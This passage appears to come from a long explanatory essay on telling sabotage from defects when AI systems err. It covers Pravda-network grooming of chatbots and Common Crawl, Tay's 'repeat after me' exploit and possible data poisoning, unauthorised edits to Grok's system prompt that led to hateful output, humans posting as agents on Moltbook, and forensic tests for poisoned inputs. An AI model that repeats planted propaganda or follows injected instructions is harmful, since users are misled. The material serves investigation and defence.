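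NewsGuard's auditors asked about each claim neutrally, then with a leading question that assumed it was true, and then with a malicious request, posing as someone who wanted text spreading it. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request may have weak safeguards, but it is following an instruction, and a web page did not necessarily mislead it. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025) gives an unpublished NewsGuard figure of about 16 percent "of all cases" for wrong answers to the neutral and leading questions. If that means 16 percent of the 300 answers to those questions, the malicious requests must have succeeded about 69 percent of the time. If it means 16 percent of all 450 answers, the rates were 24 percent for the neutral and leading questions and 53 percent for the malicious requests.

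Alyukov and colleagues asked only plain yes-or-no questions, so they left out the kind of request that produced the most false answers. Three of their questions were also about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

The date may explain some of the remaining gap between 5 percent and either 16 or 24 percent. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for nearly seven weeks. By then, a chatbot with web search could find the report and news coverage of it when a user asked about Azov fighters and an effigy. UTS (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims from NewsGuard's report and linked to fact-checkers.

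NewsGuard's later figures also fell. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24 percent of the time, counting non-answers as failures. Counted the same way, the first audit's failure rate was about 52 percent, although the two audits may not have tested the same claims.

Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. The first complaint matters more, because nobody outside NewsGuard can check the second without the prompts and rules.

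### Data voids or deliberate planting

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, meaning details missing from mainstream coverage. All 34 links came from narrow questions about such details, and none came from the three broad questions. If the network had successfully groomed the models, they argue, its pages should appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

The 34 links are weaker evidence for this pattern than their number suggests. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists the links by question, and only five of the 13 questions produced any. For three of those five, Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times it was asked, but repeated answers to the same question add little evidence about data voids beyond the first. If the five questions had been picked at random, the chance that all of them would be among the ten narrow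 ones is 252 in 1,287, or about one in five.

The study also explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation but never linked to a Pravda site. Those answers may have come from training data or from pages that Gemini read but did not cite, or Gemini may have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because different chatbots supported the same claims, but they acknowledge they could not rule it out.

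A data void and deliberate planting can also occur together, as they did in the hot dog test. A void explains why a false page reaches the answer, while grooming is a theory about why somebody published it. A saboteur's pages would succeed mainly where they had little competition, so under either theory we should expect links only on narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, and this one translates everything. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. Lawfare also attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that have spread widely online and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

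The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If voids are the problem, reliable news organisations can publish on the neglected subjects, and search engines can warn users that good sources are scarce. Blocking the Pravda sites would help against this network but leave the voids open to the next network.

### Pravda pages in the Common Crawl archive

The network could also affect models through their training data. Many developers take text from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies about 2 billion web pages in each monthly release. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 Pravda articles in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles a year later.

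DFRLab's evidence does not justify its claim that this will "almost certainly" skew future models. Even if a single monthly release held all 40,000 pieces, they would make up 0.002 percent of its pages. Developers also filter the archive before they train on it. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned the Pravda material, because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, end in December 2023, before most of that material existed.

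Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. Researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state channel RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, and the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. A Chinese network's articles never entered the archive because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software does not run.

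A completed article also does not show how a model would answer a question. A model that can reproduce a false story about laboratories may have learned from many corrections of it too, and may answer correctly when a user asks whether the laboratories exist.

### Finding the page behind a wrong answer

An investigator can start by looking for the false claim in the pages a chatbot cites, but research from 2025 suggests that this often fails. Of the 21 false answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected, only four used a Pravda link as support. In NewsGuard's audit, the 56 answers with a Pravda link could account for at most 37 percent of the roughly 151 false answers. Germain adds that some links lead to pages that do not contain the information.

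A suspicious link can also mislead an investigator, because the answer may not support the false claim on the linked page. In the Alyukov study, 30 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda did not support the false claim. Ten of them described the reports as conflicting, and only one warned that the Pravda site was a known source of disinformation. An investigator therefore has to compare the answer with the linked page.

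Asking again with search switched off tests whether the error depends on retrieved text. A model without search would probably have had no information about Germain's ranking. It might have reported this or made up a ranking, as ChatGPT did for Gizmodo when it put the journalist Kara Swisher first. Invented details tend to change between attempts, whereas a page supplies the same names each time.

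As when looking for a trigger phrase, investigators need more than one attempt with search on and more than one with it off. They should also alternate between the two within the same hour or so. If they run one set on Monday and the other on Friday, a new fact-check or a correction by the company could cause any difference in the answers.

Switching search off can wrongly rule out a page as the cause of an error when the same claim is in the training data. For example, the model might repeat the claim in the RT story about laboratories with search on or off, even though the page alone would have been enough to produce the error.

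A company that has saved the text its chatbot retrieved can remove the suspect page and run the question again with everything else unchanged. This is more precise than turning off search, which also removes the good pages. An outsider cannot remove a page from Google's index, though Germain could have deleted his own page.

As with retraining, removing only some of the copies can make a planted page seem harmless. It is safer to remove every page that makes the claim, then restore them one at a time. Some copies may be on respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's pages cited on Wikipedia and in notes that users of X attach to posts, so blocking the Pravda sites may not remove every copy of the claim.

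An operator with a saved copy can also change a detail instead of removing the page. Germain wrote in his article that he ate 7.5 hot dogs. If the operator changes this to 8.5 in the saved text and the chatbot's answer changes too, the chatbot took the figure from that page. Yager used much the same method when he renumbered station 14 at Maroochy.

A question about a nearby subject with good sources shows whether the trouble is confined to the void. After the hot dog answer, one might ask who has won the best-known professional eating contests. If one cause is at work, the tests should usually give these results:

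| Source of the error | Search off | Suspect pages removed | Nearby subject with good sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false retrieved page | Claim disappears | Claim disappears | Correct answer |
| False text in the training data | Claim remains | Claim usually remains | Usually correct |
| Invention by the model | Wrong answers, with changing details | Wrong answers, with changing details | Usually correct |
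| A defect in how the chatbot selects or reads pages | Error disappears | Other errors appear | Errors here too |

None of these tests shows why somebody wrote the page. A joke, an honest mistake and a planted lie would all give the results in the first row.

### Whether trusting the page is a fault

In a dispute over how AI Overviews present companies' brands, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the summaries are "based on what sources on the web say about a topic". On this view, an accurate summary of a false page is a correct output. The error is in the page, and the proper remedy is to act against it, as Google's spam policy does.

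Critics think the machine is defective. Landymore quotes Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, as saying that there seemed to be "no guardrails". Search specialists told Germain that these tricks would not have worked on ordinary search engines. He also recalled that AI Overviews had once advised users to put glue in pizza cheese and to eat at least one small rock a day, errors that can be explained without sabotage. Alyukov and colleagues blame gaps in coverage for most of what they saw, but add that the gaps do not absolve developers of responsibility.

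Whether the machine has a fault depends on whether its input was correct, and so on what counts as the input. Germain's claim to have won a championship was false, but the software had accurate evidence that he ranked himself first on his personal website. It made a bad inference by treating that ranking as fact. A sound answer would have been that one reporter's own site ranks him first and that no other source mentions the contest.

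This makes the critics' view more convincing for a product that gives answers instead of a list of links. Users of an ordinary search engine could see whose website they were reading. According to a study Landymore mentions, people are 58 percent less likely to click on a link when an AI summary appears above it, so any doubt about the source has to appear in the summary itself.

A chatbot that rejected every claim with a single source would reject some true ones. A small restaurant's website may be the only place that gives its opening hours, and it is usually right. If the chatbot named the source in its answer, it could still provide the hours, and users could see that Germain himself was the source of his ranking.

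## When people are blamed for a chatbot's behaviour: Tay, Grok and Moltbook

Germain admitted planting the hot dog ranking, but when a chatbot goes wrong, the public often has only the company's explanation. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay praised Hitler in 2016, the company blamed a coordinated attack by users. In February and May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed unapproved changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. In early 2026, outsiders also blamed people for posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and people did turn out to be behind some of the posts that seemed to come from rebellious machines.

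### Tay and the "coordinated attack"

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to pick up new language from the people it talked to on Twitter and two messaging services. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day it was tweeting praise of Hitler and hatred of feminists. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute, too many for anyone to read before they went out.

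Peter Lee, a vice-president of Microsoft Research, apologised two days after the release. The company said that a coordinated attack by some users had exploited a vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) noted that it did not explain what the vulnerability was. CNN described one vulnerability, which was that Tay would tweet whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". Other users found ways to trick Tay into agreeing with hateful statements.

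Microsoft's claim is easy to believe for the tweets in which Tay repeated users' own words. If Tay also learned from abusive conversations and then insulted people who asked innocent questions, that would be data poisoning, a more serious problem whose effects could outlast those conversations. Microsoft's statement did not distinguish the two cases, and an outsider could do so only by reading the message that each tweet answered.

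Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, which was reasonable, but outsiders then had to rely on screenshots that might not include the user's request. Tay also gave almost identical answers about one controversy, which led some people to suspect that staff, rather than the attackers or the software, had begun to write or edit some replies that day.

It is harder to judge whether the attack was coordinated, because five hundred people who each copied the trick from someone else's tweet would produce much the same output as five hundred who had planned it together. Statt's *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* mentions a general belief that users of the message board 4chan were responsible. Better evidence would be posts on the board calling for an attack, followed by a burst of messages from new accounts. Microsoft could have published a count of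 those accounts, but Lee's apology did not include one.

Microsoft can be criticised for not expecting the attack. It had built filters and tested Tay with a small group of users, and it hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. But neither the small-group tests nor XiaoIce's success was a good guide to how strangers on Twitter would behave. Harvard's *Tay*, an essay on the affair, suggests that a different persona and a more serious purpose might have attracted fewer vandals. The BBC's *Tay* (2016) summed up Microsoft's position as "nurture, not nature", but Microsoft had chosen whom Tay would learn from.

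Both explanations can be true, since the users were abusive and Tay's design let their abuse affect its behaviour. The design matters more for preventing a repeat because it was the part Microsoft could change.

### Grok and xAI's three explanations

Companies give a chatbot standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, which their software adds to the model's input with each user's question. One new sentence in the prompt can change thousands of answers without any change to the model. Grok answers questions on X, the social network that Musk also owns. xAI traced Grok's misbehaviour to the chatbot's instructions three times in 2025.

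In February, users found that the prompt contained an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he added that code reviewers had missed the change, that the employee "thought it would help", and that Musk was not involved.

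This is the best documented of the three episodes, because outsiders had obtained the instruction before xAI explained it. The rest of the account comes only from xAI. Even if Babuschkin was right, the change wasn't sabotage, because the employee meant to help, as Henderson did when he altered Multivac's data.

On 14 May, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said that an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported that the change had skipped the normal code review. IT-Online reported that xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it, so that the public could review every change.

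xAI did not identify the person responsible or explain exactly what had changed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok told users that its instructions required it to accept the claim as real. Like the Machine's reply about the steel in Asimov's story, this was an output of the system under suspicion. It would be better evidence if several people had obtained exactly the same wording in separate conversations, since invented details tend to vary.

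Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust that month. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible, although a later letter to the company describes xAI as having blamed that change. An instruction about one political topic would not obviously cause errors about another, so anyone judging xAI's explanation needs the text of the altered prompt.

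In July xAI blamed its own software. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the old code, published the new prompt and deleted the offensive replies.

Outsiders instead suspected a recent change to Grok's public instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed them to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If that sentence alone had been enough, the worst posts would probably have begun that weekend, but xAI said it noticed them on the morning of 8 July. The timing gives xAI's explanation some support, but the old and new instructions may have caused the posts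 only in combination. xAI could test this by running the same version of Grok with each set of instructions alone, with both and with neither.

| Episode in 2025 | Cause xAI gave | What outsiders could check | What depended on xAI's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee's change to the prompt | The instruction, which users had found | Who wrote it and why |
| May | An unauthorised change to the prompt | Grok's replies, and the prompts xAI published afterwards | The altered text, its author and how it avoided review |
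| July | An update that restored old instructions | Grok's replies until xAI deleted them, and the earlier change to the public prompt | What the update did, and whether the public prompt contributed |

Publishing Grok's prompt, as xAI promised in May, would not have revealed the cause in July, because the old instructions reached Grok through other code. A published prompt is useful evidence only if it includes everything the model received. NORAD's officers had a similar problem in 1980, when they could see their own screens but not the messages going out to the other command posts.

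A congressional task force on antisemitism asked xAI what checks it had added after May, whether the May and July updates had followed the usual process, and whether tests before release had shown any warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The question about process matters most for xAI's claim that the May update was "unauthorised", because the claim means little unless xAI can show what authorisation normally required.

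### Moltbook and the people behind some of its posts

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Many of them used OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model at intervals, gives it files describing its personality and memory, and lets it act. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion, claimed consciousness and written manifestos against humanity.

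People were responsible for some of these posts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared a post in which an agent seemed to want a place to talk where humans could not watch. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute linked two viral posts to people who were marketing AI messaging apps, Complex reported. An X user published screenshots in which he told his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", according to the Daily Dot.

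Only the post that Karpathy shared is a clear case of a person writing in a machine's name. The X user's bot may have written its plan itself, on request. Stewart found that the agents' owners had something to sell, which gives them a motive but does not prove that they wrote the posts, just as membership of the Society for Humanity did not prove sabotage. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, machine writing and something in between.

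Moltbook's own records were not reliable evidence of whether a person or an agent had written a post. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes an unprotected database that let anyone take over an agent's account or edit existing posts. The name on a post was therefore unreliable evidence of who wrote it, like the station number on a radio message at Maroochy. Wiz also found only 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. This makes the agent population look less impressive, but it does not show that the owners wrote the posts, since someone with 88 agents might well leave them to run by themselves.

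### Using posting times to separate people from machines

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the times of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", a schedule on which they check the site and decide whether to post, which according to Li happened every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post at other times will disturb that pattern.

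Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. Suppose one account's intervals are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another's are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviations are about 0.7 and 4.6 hours, so the coefficients are about 0.2 and 1.2. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

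The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Li used only the posts for timing, because an agent may comment whenever someone mentions it. Accounts needed at least five posts to be classified, which left 9,838. Li classified 15.3 percent of these as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as ambiguous. The human-influenced group therefore made up fewer than one in ten of all the accounts in the data.

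Nobody had given Li a list of posts that people were known to have prompted, so the method needed some other test. Li used an interruption of service. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and when it restarted on 3 February every agent needed new login credentials. Li reasoned that people who were actively directing their agents would reconnect them soonest. In the first six hours, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. (Li does not reconcile the second figure with the 54.8 percent.)

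### What the timing method cannot show

The interruption could have produced this result without any human intervention. Any account that posted both before and after it has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record. If an agent posts exactly every four hours and has twenty normal intervals and one of 44 hours, its coefficient is about 1.4, so Li's thresholds would label it human-influenced. An agent that kept to the four-hour schedule for the whole fourteen days, apart from the interruption, would still score slightly above 1.

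Li describes excluding intervals shorter than one second but does not mention excluding this gap. Accounts that posted within hours of the restart were probably mostly older ones whose records included the gap, whereas many of those that joined later had no gap. This difference alone could make the first group look much more irregular. Anyone with the data could check by removing the gap and recalculating.

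Li also supports the theory with contradictory claims about which accounts returned first. In one passage, Li says the irregular accounts did, because their owners were paying attention. In another, Li says the regular agents did, because they needed no reconfiguration, although all of them needed new credentials. If either order confirms the theory, the order cannot test it. Calvin's explanation of the Machines had the same problem.

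The dates are uncertain too. Li puts the start of the interruption at 17:35 on 31 January in one place, which would make it about 68 hours long, and on 1 February in another, which fits the 44 hours. The later date is more likely, because Wiz was still editing a live post early on 1 February. But Li also counts 101 comments by four heavily automated accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline whichever date is right. *Form Without Function* (2026), a larger study of Moltbook, found a spike in activity around the same time, so the site may have been only partly down.

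An agent can also post irregularly without human help. If it checks in exactly on schedule but posts at only one check in four, at random, its coefficient would be about 0.87, in the ambiguous range. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5. Li's autonomous accounts, however, made a median of 11.3 posts a day, more than the six checks that a four-hour schedule allows. Some may have followed a different schedule, perhaps one set by a simple script that published text a person had written.

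*Form Without Function* draws the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. It measured the timing of posts and comments together for the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of its study, and 99 were irregular. It judged them automated because they acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The busiest account had a median interval of 0.012 seconds between actions.

Speed is better evidence of automation than regularity, but it also has limits. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) examines an agent that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, and argues that such speeds rule out a human puppeteer. A person could not have typed the comment in that time, but could have written it earlier and used a script to post it.

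Li's most widely reported finding is that none of six viral themes, including the religion, the claims of consciousness and the hostility to humans, began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that first mentioned these themes had enough posts for Li to classify. Four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would include no autonomous ones about 51 percent of the time (0.847⁴), so the finding is very weak evidence that people started the themes.

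Li attributed four of the six themes to people. Three had begun with irregular accounts. The fourth, hostility to humans, had begun with an ambiguous one, but its share of posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent after the restart. Li took this to mean that the theme had depended on human effort. But references to "my human" also fell nearly fourfold, and Li attributed that phrase to Moltbook's own suggestions to agents. A theme may become less popular only because a joke has grown stale. Li also found the start of each theme by searching for keywords, and the earliest post this found about consciousness discussed error correction. Later posters may never have seen it.

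The evidence of a bot farm is much stronger. Four accounts posted 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on one day. That was almost a third of the comments Li collected in the first part of the study. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. People acting independently would be very unlikely to do that 877 times, but two unrelated scripts might if both answered every new post. Li accepts that there may have been several operators. Microsoft could have looked for a similar pattern among the accounts that provoked Tay.

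Li acknowledges most of the general weaknesses, including the lack of known examples and the possibility that an owner could imitate a heartbeat. Li wrote the preprint in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain. The timing classes were not associated with either the wording of the posts or the owners' profiles. Li takes this to mean that timing, wording and profiles measure different kinds of human influence, but we would also expect this result if timing did not measure human influence at all.

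Even a perfect timing test would show only whether somebody had interrupted an agent's schedule. An owner could write a personality file telling an agent to despise humanity, and it would then post contemptuous messages every four hours without further intervention. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that builds agents, as saying that people are "involved at every step of the process". If so, asking how specific their instructions were is more useful than asking whether they were involved. Telling an agent to discuss life as an AI leaves much more of the content up to the machine than telling it to threaten a revolt.

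### Who gains from each explanation

A developer that blames saboteurs can present its product as sound and itself as a victim. Its critics have reasons to prefer the explanation that the machine is defective, because a defect makes a better case for regulation and often a better story. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had interfered with Grok for political reasons. The February instruction protected Musk, but that alone doesn't establish whether he asked for it or an employee wanted to please him.

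Unlike Microsoft and xAI, Moltbook's founder and the agents' owners had reason not to blame people. They attracted attention when the machines seemed to act by themselves, so evidence that people were writing the posts was bad for them.

A company's explanation deserves more trust when it makes the company look bad. By that standard, xAI's statement in July looks more credible than Microsoft's in 2016, because xAI blamed its own update. But xAI also stressed that the problem was separate from the underlying language model, its most valuable product. A bad update was less embarrassing than a bad model or a deliberate policy. The May explanation was embarrassing too, since xAI had to admit that someone could change Grok's instructions without review.

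Interested parties often tell the truth, and a third party with the right records could check their claims. At Maroochy, a court could compare the contractor's account with evidence from Boden's laptop. The public evidence about Tay and Grok does not allow a comparable check.

### Records that would let a third party decide

A record of Grok's instructions over time would do the most to settle the disputes about its answers. It would need to contain every version of the prompt, when each was in use, and the complete input for each disputed answer, including anything other code had added. An investigator could then re-run the questions on the same version of the model with the old and new instructions to see which produced the bad answers. xAI could show these records to an outside auditor without making users' conversations public.

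A change log would show who submitted a change, who approved it and when it went live. It could distinguish the February change, which reviewers reportedly missed, from the May change, which reportedly never reached them. The suspected employee must not be able to edit the log. The log would not show whether a manager had asked for the change, so the investigator would also need the company's internal messages about it.

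The most useful records for Tay would cover which accounts wrote to it, when they started, and what each had said just before an offensive reply. Microsoft would also have to keep private copies of the tweets it deleted. Together, these records would show how many replies simply repeated users' words and whether the users had acted together. Harmful replies to users who had done nothing to provoke them would count against Microsoft's explanation, unless the company could trace those replies to what earlier users had taught the bot.

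Moltbook's account data would be weaker evidence. While the database was exposed, anyone with an agent's key could post under its name. The site received only the finished text, according to Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher who also found the open database. He said in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that it was "close to impossible to measure" what had produced that text. Evidence of its origin would be on the owner's computer or with the company that supplied the language model. If a log from either contained the same words as the post, the model had probably produced them, and the prompt recorded with them would show how much a person had asked for.

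## What to check, and in what order, when a system starts to err

Outsiders could not determine what had gone wrong with Tay or Grok because the companies held the records. An operator whose own system starts to err has the records, or can start keeping them, and can choose which tests to run. The order matters because some evidence disappears within hours, and some tests alter the system or alert a saboteur. It is best to save the short-lived evidence first, then run the tests that carry neither risk, and then change the live system.

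Suppose an advisory system at a waterworks recommends how much chemical to add to reservoir water to make the dirt settle. It relies on a sensor that measures the cloudiness of the incoming water. One morning it recommends 20 kilograms an hour, the staff add that amount, and the treated water is still cloudy. The advisory system may have a fault, the sensor may be broken, or somebody may be falsifying the sensor's readings. The water may also have changed in a way the designers never considered.

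The staff first have to protect the people who drink the water, for example by setting the dose by hand. They should then save the evidence before restarting or reinstalling anything, because a restart can erase it.

### Saving the evidence that will not last

The staff should copy the sensor readings, the recommendation, and the software with its settings, and record how much chemical they actually added. Without that figure, nobody can later rule out that the advice was good and the staff ignored it. For a chatbot, the copy should include everything the model received, such as its standing instructions and any retrieved pages.

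Such records take little space for a sensor. One reading a second comes to about 31.5 million a year, which at 16 bytes each fill about half a gigabyte. Records of conversations take more space and raise privacy questions.

The staff should also calculate a *hash* of each file, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's contents. Changing a single reading changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Someone outside the control room should keep the hashes, because a person who can alter both a file and its hash can make them match again.

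If somebody falsified the readings before they reached the recorder, the saved record will contain the false readings, and its hash will show only that nobody has changed them since.

The water is also evidence, but it will be gone by the afternoon, so a technician should fill a jar at once and have a laboratory measure its cloudiness. This takes someone an hour or two. If the laboratory finds 10 units where the sensor recorded 6, the input was false. If both readings are 10, the staff should suspect the machine, or a change in the water that the sensor does not measure.

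A technician checking a water sensor should take one sample beside it and another upstream, because if someone is trickling clean tap water past the sensor, the sample taken beside it will match its readings. A mismatch between a sample and the readings does not show whether the sensor is broken or somebody has tampered with its readings. Testing the sensor on a bench helps, because if it works there, the problem is probably in its surroundings or somewhere between it and the machine that uses its readings.

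When operators have only minutes to act, an independent measurement may be the only test worth running. It was enough for NORAD's officers to determine that no missiles were coming, and they could leave the engineers to find the cause.

### Testing the machine

A known-answer test comes next because it is quick and needs no second machine. To find the right dose for the water in the jar, the engineers can add different amounts of chemical to several samples and see which clears. If 30 kilograms an hour is right for a cloudiness of 10, they enter 10 and see whether the machine recommends 30. They have to make sure nobody acts on the test answer, as NORAD learned from its exercise data.

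A wrong answer suggests that the problem is in the machine. But the test can miss an intermittent fault or a backdoor, because a right answer shows only that the machine handled that input correctly at that moment.

For the re-run test, the engineers give the recorded inputs to a trusted copy of the machine. This takes longer because the copy must have the same version and settings, and nobody can have had the chance to alter it. If the copy recommends 30 where the live machine recommended 20, the live machine probably has a fault, although the record might also differ from what the machine received. Comparing the hash of the live software with that of the original release would show whether anyone had changed it. A change would not prove sabotage, since a technician may have installed an update and forgotten to log it.

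Even if the copy also recommends 20, the fault may lie in the machine rather than the input. The copy has the same design as the original, so both will make the same error if the designers made a mistake in the formula or somebody poisoned the data both machines learned from.

Suppose that, of 100 errors like this one, 30 come from a fault in one machine, 50 from false input and 20 from a defect that every copy shares. The trusted copy will repeat the error in the last two groups, which total 70 cases. An engineer who concluded that the machine was sound whenever the copy repeated the error would be wrong in 20 of those 70 cases, or about 29 percent.

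The engineers can separate these two groups by correcting the input. They replace the recorded 6 with the laboratory's 10 and run the copy again. If it recommends 30, the false reading is enough to explain the error. If it still recommends 20, the defect is in the design or the training. If no true value is available, they can try software that a different team wrote, though both teams may make the same mistake if they worked from the same faulty specification.

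Engineers need to run each test on a language model many times and, if they suspect poisoning, compare the model with a version from before the suspect data arrived. The methods published in 2025 and 2026 for tracing a bad output to its training data can identify data that may have caused the output, but can't prove that it did.

### Checking where the data came from

A provenance record narrows the search to the places where somebody could have introduced the false data. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts, recommends a demanding version, a cryptographically signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Each person who revises the data should also sign the revision.

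Operators can build such a ledger by putting the hash of each entry into the next one. If somebody alters Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. To hide the change, the saboteur would have to rewrite every later entry and forge its signature.

Signing each message would have made Boden's attack on Maroochy harder, though a stolen device can still sign false messages. A working sensor will also sign a misleading reading if someone trickles tap water past it. NSA, CISA and FBI give a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed details of who made or edited a file. They help to show whether a file is authentic, but not whether its contents are true.

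The ledger's main drawback is that the operator has to set it up before anything goes wrong. An investigator who starts one after the first error, as at Maroochy, will learn nothing from it about the earlier data.

### Looking for a pattern

When and where errors occur can suggest a cause without anyone touching the system. If every waterworks with the same software went wrong after the same update, the update is the obvious thing to suspect. If only one sensor gives low readings, the cause is probably local. This check requires little more than the time to collect reports, but people easily see false patterns in a small number of cases.

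Suppose the waterworks has had eight bad mornings, all on the shifts of one operator who works one shift in four. If errors fell on shifts at random, the chance of this would be (1/4)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. The pattern may still have an innocent explanation. He may work the only shift during which a pump is cleaned, and the cleaning may upset the sensor, or he may be the only operator who reports cloudy water. The manager should check the treated-water records for the other shifts before suspecting him.

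Who benefits from an error is the least reliable guide to its cause, as Byerley's case against the Society for Humanity showed. A fair test would count the errors that hurt a suspect as well as those that helped, and the times the system worked properly when an error would have helped the suspect. Even then, the people behind a false signal may gain nothing from the error, as with the military transmitters that misled airliners.

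### Making a change that the saboteur does not know about

Yager's renumbering of station 14 at Maroochy worked because the intruder's messages still carried the old number after genuine ones had switched to the new one. Operators can do something similar with sensors. Taheri and colleagues describe an earlier method, sensor coding, which changes the readings in a way that exposes an attacker who alters them on their way to the control room.

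In a simple version, the waterworks sensor multiplies every reading by a secret number that changes each hour, and the machine divides what it receives by the same number. If the true cloudiness is 10 and the secret number is 2, the sensor sends 20. A saboteur who subtracts 4 from every message turns this into 16, and the machine gets 8. When the secret number changes to 5, the sensor sends 50, the saboteur makes it 46, and the machine gets 9.2. The readings jump whenever the secret number changes, although the water is the same.

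The method does not detect a saboteur who reduces every message by 40 percent, because the machine will then read 6 whatever the secret number is. Innocent causes can also produce jumps. If its clock is slow, the sensor will keep multiplying by the old number after the machine has switched to the new one. Taheri and colleagues consider it a drawback that sensor coding cannot distinguish faults from attacks.

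A deliberate change comes last because it disturbs a working system and may cause an error. It can also alert the saboteur, who may stop until the engineers stop investigating. Only the people who make the change should know about it, though keeping it secret is awkward when the suspect might be a colleague.

The table gives the usual result of each test if only one cause is at work. A poisoned model belongs in the second column.

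| Test | Fault in one machine | Defect in every copy | Broken sensor | Planted readings | Real change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Agrees with the input | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Known-answer test | Wrong answer | Wrong if the test reaches the defect | Right answer | Right answer | Right for familiar conditions |
| Re-run on a trusted copy | Error disappears | Error remains | Error remains | Error remains | Error remains |
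| Provenance record | In order | May reveal suspect training data | In order | May reveal an unknown source or change | In order |
| Pattern of errors | Follows one machine | Follows the software version | Follows one sensor | May follow somebody's access | Follows the season or some other outside event |
| Secret change to the readings | Readings follow it | Readings follow it | Readings may not follow it | Readings often fail to follow it | Readings follow it |

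A broken sensor and planted readings are the hardest causes to separate, because the input is false in both cases. A secretly damaged machine would also give the results in the first column. In these cases, the operator needs evidence about people, such as an unexplained login or a radio in the back of a car.

### How much to believe a positive test

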